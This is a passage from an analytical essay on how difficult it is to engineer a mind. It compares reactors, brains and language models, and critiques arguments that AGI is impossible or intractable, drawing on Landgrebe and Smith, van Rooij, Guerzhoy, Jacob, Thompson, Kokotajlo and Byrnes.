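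The table compares Chicago Pile-1, a commercial nuclear plant, the human brain and a large language model on all seven measures. Entries marked J are judgements.

| Measure | Chicago Pile-1 | Commercial nuclear plant | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 40,000 bricks (Fermi's figure) and 22,000 slugs (Argonne's figure) | Very many, of many different kinds (J) | Tens of billions of nerve cells, by standard estimates | Billions of weights, in a few repeated kinds of layer (J) |
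| Parts affected by one change | Few; the team tested each lattice separately, as Smyth records | Many (J) | Probably many, some of them far apart (J) | Many weights, but training adjusts them together (J) |
| Shortest adequate instructions | Short: a repeating pattern and strict limits on impurities (J) | Very long (J) | Fairly short as a recipe, vast as a blueprint (J, using Simon's distinction) | A short program plus a huge amount of text (J) |
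| Known principles | Yes; Fermi's estimates of k were off by 0.003 or 0.004 | Yes for the chain reaction, less so for materials and construction (J) | Known for single cells in large part, not for thought (J) | Known for each step of arithmetic, not for overall behaviour (J) |
| Testable success | Yes: the reaction sustains itself | Yes for power output; hard for rare combinations of failures (J) | No agreed test for having built an equivalent (J) | Yes for tasks with checkable answers; hard for judgement (J) |
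| Cost and length of a trial | About two weeks to stack; $1.5 million or $2.7 million for the project | 72 to 98 months in the cost models that Forsyth and colleagues use; billions of dollars | About two decades for a person to grow up (J) | Hours and little money for a small network; months and a fortune for the largest (J) |
| Tolerance for error | Narrow margin in k, but low power and slow growth | Low; Perrow rates it as tightly coupled | High for the loss of a few cells (J) | High for small changes to weights; unclear for errors in its goals (J) |

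A nuclear plant and a language model are difficult to engineer in almost opposite ways. Engineers understand the physics of a plant very well, but each full-scale trial is so slow and expensive that they get few chances to correct the rest of the design. Developers understand much less about why a language model behaves as it does, but they can run many small trials and keep whatever works. The model also has far more adjustable parts than the plant, though people have to write far fewer instructions to make it.

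Chicago Pile-1 and a commercial nuclear plant work on the same principles but differ sharply in difficulty. Chicago Pile-1 was easy on nearly every measure once its team had pure enough materials. A commercial plant, which has to run at high power for decades, is hard on most of them. Knowing the principles is therefore little help in forecasting how long a project will take.

Nobody has a sensible way to add the seven rows into one score, because a missing theory and a seven-year construction schedule have no common unit. The rows also matter differently for building a mind and for controlling one. Cheap trials and a clear test can make up for a missing theory when the aim is a system that performs well, since a failed attempt wastes only time and money. They help much less with control if the failure that matters is one the tests don't detect or the developers can't undo.

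## Is a mind the kind of system that cannot be engineered at all?

The seven measures of difficulty all assume that engineers could build a mind if they had enough time, money and skill. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), argue that they never could. They define AGI as an AI whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

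1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate, or imitate in software, the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system as they produce thought).
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
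5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Something is mathematically impossible if no solution can exist. One of their examples is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Given such a program, a programmer could use it to write another one that checks the prediction about itself and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

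They mainly mean the mathematical sense when they call AGI impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if it has any of seven properties, and a *logic system* if it has none. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets the properties out (he is not the Herbert Simon who wrote about watchmakers):

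- Evolutionary character: the system gains and loses elements, and may acquire new kinds of element or interaction.
- Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of element play different roles, as proteins do in a cell. In a Newtonian system, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to work out every interaction.
- Force overlay: several of the four basic forces of physics act at once.
- Non-ergodicity: averaging over the states the system could be in does not reveal the path it will take.
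- Drivenness: a steady supply of energy stops the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context-dependence: the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- Chaos: small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Landgrebe and Smith say human intelligence has all seven. Simon is less sure, because researchers still debate how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

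Their own example of a logic system is a nuclear reactor, which they say becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. It is easy to see what they mean. While operators hold the multiplication factor close to 1, a short formula describes how the power changes. In a meltdown, fuel, cladding and steel melt together into new materials and flow out of the places where the designers put them. (This matters more for controlling a reactor than for building one.)

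However, even a reactor in normal operation has at least one of the seven properties. It is driven, because fission constantly supplies energy that keeps it hotter than its surroundings. The water that cools the fuel is also usually turbulent, and Landgrebe and Smith consider turbulence one of the simplest kinds of complex system. If one property is enough to make a system complex, a reactor is complex even when running normally. Engineers can still build one because they only need to know how much heat the water carries away on average, which they can measure without predicting every eddy.

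Landgrebe and Smith partly allow for this. They accept that physicists can derive simplified models from nature that are good enough for engineers to build logic systems with, but say that these models were hard to derive and cover only a tiny sample of complex systems. If so, complexity alone does not rule out a useful model. Whether intelligence has one is a research question that no general theorem about complex systems has settled.

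### Unpredictable but easy to simulate: the Pólya urn

Two of the properties that are supposed to make modelling impossible appear in a very simple game. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the book's description of complex systems as non-ergodic and "non-Markovian". The behavior of a non-Markovian, or history-dependent, system depends on more than the one or two steps just before. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works.

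The game is known as a Pólya urn, after the mathematician George Pólya. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, return it together with another of the same colour, and repeat. If the urn holds R red balls and B blue ones, the chance that the next ball is red is

R / (R + B).

Suppose the first ball is red. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance that the first two draws are both red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. However many draws there are, every possible number of reds is equally likely. After 99 draws, each number from 0 to 99 has probability 1/100.

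Each new ball changes the share of red less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can shift the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the share settles down. But it settles at a different value in each run, depending heavily on chance in the first few draws. One run might end up 80% red and another 30%. The process is non-ergodic because the average over many runs, 50%, is a poor guide to any single run. With a fair coin, by contrast, the share of heads approaches 50% in every long run.

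The urn is history-dependent because the colour of the last ball is of little help in predicting the next one. A player needs to know the result of every draw so far or count the balls in the urn, which works just as well.

Nobody can say before a run begins where it will end. Yet a short program simulates the process perfectly:

```
import random
red, blue = 1, 1
for draw in range(10000):
    if random.random() < red / (red + blue):
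        red += 1
    else:
        blue += 1
print(red / (red + blue))
```

The program produces new runs that no statistical test could tell from those of a real urn, but it can't predict what a particular urn will do. If "predict" means forecasting one particular run, the urn is therefore a counterexample to the premise that engineers need a model that predicts a system's behaviour before they can emulate it. If "predict" only means getting the possible runs and their probabilities right, the program does have such a model, but then a system can be non-ergodic and history-dependent and still be modelled in this way.

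Landgrebe and Smith would probably call the urn a logic system, judging by their 2024 reply to similar examples. They discussed Penrose tiling, a pattern that never repeats although it follows simple rules, and said that a logic system can produce output that resembles a complex system's in some respects without being a complex system itself. But by their definition a logic system has none of the seven properties, and the urn is non-ergodic, which is one of the seven.

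They could also fall back on a narrower claim. Elsewhere in the same reply they say that mathematics cannot capture a system that is non-ergodic and driven and has an unstable, changing set of possible states. The urn only ever contains two colours, but a variant called Hoppe's urn partly answers this point by adding a black ball. Whenever someone draws the black ball, they return it along with a ball of a colour not yet in the urn. New kinds of element then keep appearing, and the program needs only a few more lines.

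A more serious difference is that the programmer knows the urn's rule, while nobody knows the brain's. This may make a mind very hard to build, but it doesn't show that building one is mathematically impossible.

### Would an approximation be enough?

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". One is that mathematicians don't currently know how to model complex systems, and the other is that no way to model them could exist. Only the second would make AGI mathematically impossible, and he finds no proof of it in their book comparable to the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

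The book's foreword says instead that success would require discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought such discoveries would never be made. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority. Hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that the limit lies in the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological. They argue that people can describe regularities but not irregularities. This claim is weaker than the book's. No possible mathematician could solve the halting problem, whereas a biological limit would apply only to human ones, and establishing it would take evidence from biology or psychology.

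Rapaport also asks why a model would have to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith write that for an AGI meant to replace humans in complex tasks, "inexact predictions are insufficient". But humans don't make exact predictions either. To be useful, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not a mathematical proof of safety.

They reply that perfection plays no role in their argument, because nobody knows how to model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, at any level of exactness. In the book, though, they argue that approximations in particular must fail because their results drift away from reality exponentially. The arithmetic is sound. If a forecast starts with an error of one part in a million and the error doubles every hour, it grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, in 20 hours, and the forecast is worthless.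 But this drift matters much less when new observations can correct it, as when a driver checks the road every second instead of forecasting the whole journey.

Rapaport's last point is that AI researchers usually want a machine that can do what intelligent people do, and it may not have to work the same way. Two programs, for example, can sort the same list by different methods. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so an AGI only has to fall somewhere within that range. If he is right, emulating the nervous system is only one of the possible routes to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith say that elsewhere in the book they reject the alternatives, and they insist that details such as turbulence matter. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking, they answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it and that the brain's electric currents have similar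 features. This doesn't show that thinking depends on turbulence.

### Copying one system or making another like it

Jonathan Simon distinguishes between reproducing a particular system exactly and building one that behaves like others of its kind. Forecasters may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can still build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, it may be impossible to make a perfect digital copy of a particular person, but an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

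In a separate essay, Simon accuses Landgrebe and Smith of assuming that a model must share the properties of what it models. A flat map can represent a mountain range, so a program with fixed rules might represent something that doesn't follow fixed rules. His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These two rules can generate intricate patterns that grow, move and collide.

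Landgrebe and Smith answer that the output only mimics some aspects of a complex system, just as ChatGPT's output resembles a human's without making ChatGPT a complex system. But they define AGI partly by how well it copes with the world. A machine that coped as well as a person would meet that part of the definition whether or not it was complex inside. To rule out such a machine, they need to show that the resemblance must fail somewhere. Their examples of where it would fail are looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler wittily.

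Simon also doubts that digital systems lack the seven properties. A neural network's weights keep changing during training, and the process can get stuck in different places depending on where it started, which makes it non-ergodic. It can also be close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a trained network behaves deterministically when run on a computer. They describe a language model as a very long equation with billions of parameters, which makes it complicated but not complex. That describes the finished network fairly, but Simon's strongest examples come from training.

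Simon also objects to an argument that he traces mainly to an earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith, from 2021. It holds that an AGI would have to cope with complex systems in its surroundings, such as the weather or the stock market, and would need full models of them to do so. Simon replies that if coping takes a full model, humans don't cope with hurricanes or market crashes either. If rough models are enough for humans, they may be enough for machines. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the version of the argument in Simon's essay was flawed, but denied having made it.

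### Could an artefact evolve?

Two other critics, Schulz and Hastings, suggest that people might create artefacts that then evolve, so that engineers would not have to plan the resulting intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say this is impossible because engineers design every machine from a model with a fixed phase space, the set of all states the machine could ever be in, and living things have no fixed phase space.

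The reply depends partly on Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a machine as a logic system that humans have planned to behave in an intended way. Under this definition, anything that developed unplanned abilities would no longer count as a machine. The definition may be reasonable, but it doesn't determine what people can make. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. Simon mentions an intermediate case, the neural organoid, which is a programmable assembly of living nerve cells.

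Schulz and Hastings also took Landgrebe and Smith to hold that a machine must have a mathematical model that predicts and verifies its behaviour in any situation. Landgrebe and Smith denied this. They said that a machine needs a testing scheme, which need not be mathematical, and gave the example of car and aeroplane tyres, for which they say no mathematical model of braking by friction exists. This concession weakens their main argument considerably, because if engineers can build tyres by testing them, the lack of a predictive model is not enough to show that they can't build a mind.

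Deep neural networks are an even clearer case. Landgrebe has compared their design to alchemy because developers try different data and network layouts until one works. He made the comparison when writing about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and that he regards as a magnificent achievement. Its developers succeeded without a theory for predicting which design would work.

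### Language models and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith classed ChatGPT as narrow AI in 2024 because, they argued, general AI must be able to respond to situations beyond its training material. They also claimed that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, could not find new solutions to unfamiliar problems, and that AlphaFold did worse on proteins unlike those already known.

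Mathematics is a good test because a solution to an open problem cannot be in the training material. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

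Soon afterwards, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient methods can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

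On a plain reading, these results refute the 2024 claim. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the problems still pertained to their training material. But a human mathematician's discoveries pertain to what she studied in the same sense, so the claim would no longer describe a weakness specific to machines.

They might also appeal to their definition of intelligence, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. This definition requires an organism to respond suddenly and appropriately to a novel situation, without trial and error. An AI model that tries several approaches before it finds a proof would fail this test, as would most mathematicians.

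A better reply is that mathematics is unusual in having fixed rules and answers that people can check, which a playground lacks. Epoch AI tested AI models on its own research and found that they are still weaker at work that requires judgement, so success in mathematics doesn't prove that they can handle every kind of new situation. But it does show that a system can handle one very demanding kind without emulating the human nervous system.

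Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could collect enough examples of conversation to train a machine, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. The numbers do grow that fast. If a speaker has 100 sensible things to say at each turn, six turns allow 100⁶, or a trillion, conversations. But this would only be an obstacle if a learner had to see every conversation in advance, and children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of them.

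The main argument doesn't depend on the claim about novelty, and someone can still hold that no machine will match humans at everything. However, the list of things that machines supposedly can't do is getting shorter, and some researchers think the list no longer matters. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, who argue that by reasonable standards generally intelligent AI already exists. Landgrebe and Smith would reject those standards, because they think a machine that computes likely sequences of symbols understands nothing. But that objection is to calling the machine intelligent, and doesn't limit what the machine can do.

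### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith deny that the mind works like a computer. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that it does, but still say they have proved mathematically that nobody will build a human-like mind in the foreseeable future by training a system on data.

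Their proof is about how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. If n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer can do in an instant. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, far too many for any computer.

An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build an AI that behaves like a human. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things that humans might do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

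Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that are human-like in s. The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour. The first term on the right is the probability of picking one by chance, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, chance is 1%, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

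The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable uses a method called reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets examples that each pair a string of binary digits, x, with a single digit, y, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can work out y from x every time, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

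Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they described human behaviour, and it would produce a program. She could then test the program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the program that did best. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. She would therefore have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, on standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can do this, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

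Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like in casual tests but will deviate from human behaviour in an enormous number of situations. They think splitting the mind into separate abilities wouldn't help, because recombining them would be intractable too.

### Whose data does the proof cover?

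*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof has a gap. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D stands for human behaviour. In the reduction, however, the examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance, and D can be almost any distribution. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on those examples. Dr. Ingenia then couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

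Human behaviour and photographs both have regularities. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. Learning methods can use these regularities. Researchers believe that convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition, are easy to train on photographs because their layout suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy calls this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. It may make a problem easy to solve even when a blind search would take far too long.

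He illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof leaves its mathematical structure unchanged. The proof would then show that no computer can efficiently learn to recognise the pictures, but neural networks were already doing so in 2012.

Language models provide a similar check, with the beginning of a text as the situation and the next word as the human behaviour. A word picked at random from the dictionary would hardly ever fit, but a trained model usually finds one that does. Van Rooij and colleagues could rightly answer that their theorem is about how the work grows, so success with texts of one length proves nothing about much longer or more complicated situations. But they have not shown that the work grows in this way for human behaviour.

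Guerzhoy doubts that anyone could easily repair the proof. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. One could try to show instead that some part of human behaviour is impossible to learn, on the grounds that people can carry out any algorithm, but people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, learning becomes easier. If the data lack crucial information, failure is unsurprising. No method could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, for example, but this hardly counts as a limit on intelligence.

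Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks the proof does establish that some functions are impossible to learn efficiently, even though a computer can easily generate examples of them. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that not every function is learnable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened, or computer scientists are wrong to believe that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems can't be solved efficiently even though their answers can be checked quickly. He would sooner doubt the conjecture. The argument doesn't apply directly to AI-by-Learning, since evolution did not work from samples of human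 behaviour, but it does count against any broader claim that no feasible process can produce a mind.

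## Is the brain's messiness evidence that building a mind is hard?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a mind. People more often argue that it is possible but will take a very long time, because the brain is enormously complicated and much of its structure is an accident of history. This argument works only if the brain is very hard to understand and people have to understand it before they can build a mind. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

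### Evolution as a tinkerer

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the classic account of why living things are so untidy, the biologist François Jacob argues that natural selection works like a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works to a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one gets close to the best that current technology allows. A tinkerer has no definite plan and makes do with odds and ends, for example by turning a broken chair into a radio cabinet.

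Lungs are one of his examples. Certain freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, and began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger surface there did better, so over many generations pouches formed and grew into lungs, although an engineer designing a lung would be unlikely to start from an oesophagus.

Jacob's last example is the human brain. He describes a neocortex, which handles thought, on top of an older structure that governs emotion, and says the two were never fully coordinated. He compares this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart. Many neuroscientists have since rejected the idea that the brain evolved by adding new layers over old ones, but his broader point that evolution modifies what already exists doesn't depend on it.

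Jacob was not writing about AI, but Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves applied a similar view of the brain to AI in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expects a "singularity" by 2045, when AI surpasses human intelligence by so much that nobody can foresee what follows.

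Allen and Greaves describe a "complexity brake" that slows progress in understanding natural systems, because the more scientists learn about a system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. *The Complexity Brake*, by Kling, quotes them contrasting a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain's circuits, each of which evolution and environment have refined individually. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain is like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

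AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to take until after 2045. Duplicating a brain still requires understanding it, because even a good scan would leave out how its parts behave. They thought AI research was far from creating an equivalent from scratch and unlikely to speed up.

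AI Impacts objects that the article doesn't measure how fast either field is moving or how far it has to go, so nobody can conclude "not by 2045" from "slow". The forecast about starting from scratch has also held up poorly, since AI systems have improved very quickly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without any breakthrough in neuroscience. The remaining claim, about understanding the brain, may well be right.

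### Three small systems that are hard to explain

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described using artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The output had to be a steady high voltage for one tone and zero for the other. The circuit ran on a reconfigurable chip, an array of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 binary digits specified everything in it.

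A program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the output differed between the two pitches. It then produced 50 new strings, copying the best one unchanged and making the rest by mixing higher-scoring strings and adding a few random changes. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks, by which time the circuit worked perfectly.

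Thompson found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered (other accounts say 37 logic gates). A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The design also depended on the particular patch of silicon. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

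Researchers who later probed the circuit explained most of it, but not how it measured time. As far as they could tell, nothing happened inside it during almost all of each input pulse. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ended, the output correctly reflected how long the pulse had lasted. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. They guessed that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip. They could still show that the circuit was very unlikely to go wrong after long use, because every pulse reset it to the same state.

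Follow-up work became difficult when the manufacturer discontinued the chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived the method on a newer chip and evolved two simpler circuits. They also loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four supposedly identical chips and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 million cycles a second. Engineers normally design circuits so that such differences don't matter, but an evolved circuit can depend on them.

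Real nerve cells cause similar trouble. The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons, drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Neuroscientists know which of its cells connect to which. Yet according to *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, Eve Marder's research group could not fully explain even some small parts of the system after decades of experiments and computer modelling. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and it can change its composition and function over time. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI, quotes the book in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, but says that he has not checked its examples himself.

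The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a wiring diagram of them in 1986. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is or how chemical signals alter a cell's response. By the mid-2020s, simulations based on the diagram reproduced some of the worm's behaviour, such as crawling, but not all of it. Byrnes doubts that scientists will fully explain even the simplest worm nervous system in the foreseeable future.

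Thirty neurons have occupied a research field for decades, so Allen and Greaves are probably right that a full account of the human brain is a long way off. But Thompson's experiment shows that the difficulty of understanding a system may be poor evidence that its task is difficult. His evolved circuit is hard to understand, yet it only tells two tones apart, which he points out would be trivially easy for a circuit with a clock because it could time the pulses.

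### Why a messy brain is no surprise

Kokotajlo accepts that the brain is complicated, mysterious and efficient, but argues that it would be all of these whether AI was easy or hard to build. He gives five reasons to think human brains would look exactly as they do now even if powerful AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, with ten times as much training.

Evolved creatures are generally hard to understand, even where a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers flew, people watched buzzards soar without flapping and guessed that the birds drew some mysterious lift from the air. Few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Engineers still lack a comprehensive theory of flapping flight, but they can build aeroplanes without one because aeroplanes don't need to flap.

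Size is another reason. A brain ten times larger would use ten times as much energy, make the animal less mobile and be hard to fit through the birth canal, so evolution favours clever ways to make a small brain more capable. A childhood ten times as long would also leave an animal far more exposed to predators and accidents, so it is safer for some behaviour to be instinctive. A company training a neural network can often just buy more computers and run them for longer.

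Kokotajlo adds that evolution can easily produce clever refinements, because it already tests variations on millions of individuals over millions of generations. Finally, an animal with no instincts might be highly capable but not care about survival or offspring, so he suggests that most of the brain's complexity may be there to give the animal the right goals rather than to make it capable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the logic explicit. Let "hard" mean that a mind needs much of the brain's intricate structure, and "easy" that a simple design will do. "Messy" stands for the observation that the brain is complicated and poorly understood. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true,

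P(hard | messy) / P(easy | messy) = [P(messy | hard) / P(messy | easy)] × [P(hard) / P(easy)].

The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observation favours "hard" over "easy". Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that someone starts out thinking the two equally likely, and expects evolution to produce a messy brain with probability 99% if minds are hard to build and 95% if they are easy. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so learning that the brain is messy raises her probability of "hard" from 50% to about 51%.

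Listing more puzzling features of the brain doesn't help much, because they share a cause. Anyone who knows that evolution produces complicated things will expect many such features, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Ten features with a ratio of 1.04 each would raise the probability to about 60% only if each were separate evidence.

The disagreement is therefore about the 95% figure. Someone who thinks evolution would find an available tidy design half the time would use 50% instead. The likelihood ratio is then 1.98, and the probability of "hard" rises to 66%. Herbert Simon's argument that evolution favours stable, fairly separate modules somewhat supports a lower figure. Kokotajlo's five reasons support a higher one, and they seem stronger, because even a brain made of neat modules could be full of shortcuts that save energy or learning time.

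How often a trait has evolved may be better evidence of difficulty than the brain's messiness. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but only one living species has developed science and advanced technology. That rarity is more likely if intelligence is hard to evolve, although it could also mean that very large brains are seldom worth the energy they use.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 should barely change people's estimates of how hard AI is, so Kokotajlo's reply gives no reason to think that AI is easy. He uses data on engines from the history of flight to make that case.

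### What a circuit does and how it does it

According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves also pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. This is true, but the inventors of the aeroplane never had to simulate a bird. They needed to know that wings produce lift, and then find their own way to produce it.

Byrnes makes the same distinction for the brain. He thinks some circuits work in ways that are inscrutable for all practical purposes, because neurons have many side effects and evolution may use any of them. But he argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary software that does the same. An animal survives by exploiting regularities in its surroundings, so those regularities should explain why the circuit is useful.

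The stomatogastric ganglion is his best example. Its mechanism has defeated decades of research, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which takes one line of Python:

```
signal = math.sin(2 * math.pi * t)
```

If t is the time in seconds, the signal rises and falls once a second. The line doesn't do everything the ganglion does, because a lobster's rhythm also has to adjust to hormones and survive changes in temperature. A programmer can replace only the parts of the ganglion's function that somebody has identified.

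Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex. He regards it as a large and fairly uniform learning machine that finds patterns, makes predictions and chooses actions that bring rewards. On this view, anything that helps it do this should have an explanation, such as that it improves predictions or makes a search more efficient.

He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain evolved instincts. If an instinct helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, evolution would keep it because it helped slightly more often than it hurt. But nobody could neatly explain what it is for.

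This leads him to the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a 100-neuron worm. He is using two different standards of understanding. For human intelligence, researchers need to explain a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine. For the worm, he means explaining every way its nervous system helps it reproduce, including responses to events that might occur once in five generations. Explaining one particular behaviour of a worm would be much easier.

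The distinction helps explain why experts disagree so much about timing. A neuroscientist who wants to know how every circuit works can reasonably expect to need centuries, while someone who wants only the useful functions may expect to need decades. But Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and says many people who know more than he does disagree. If intelligence consists of a great many separate tools, as the economist Robin Hanson believes, identifying them all could take a very long time even if each is simple.

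In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says that AGI won't need the complicated social instincts that separate humans from rats, but that understanding them would be "awfully helpful" for making AGI aligned. He expects them to be harder to understand than the neocortex. If he is right, and if Kokotajlo is right that much of the brain's complexity is there to supply goals, then developers can leave out the messiest parts of the brain and still get a capable system, but they would need another way to give it the goals they intend.

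### How much of the brain's design is in the genome?

Kurzweil has tried to put a number on the brain's complexity by measuring the genome. Human DNA contains about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, which takes two binary digits, or bits, to record. At eight bits to a byte, the whole genome comes to

3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes,

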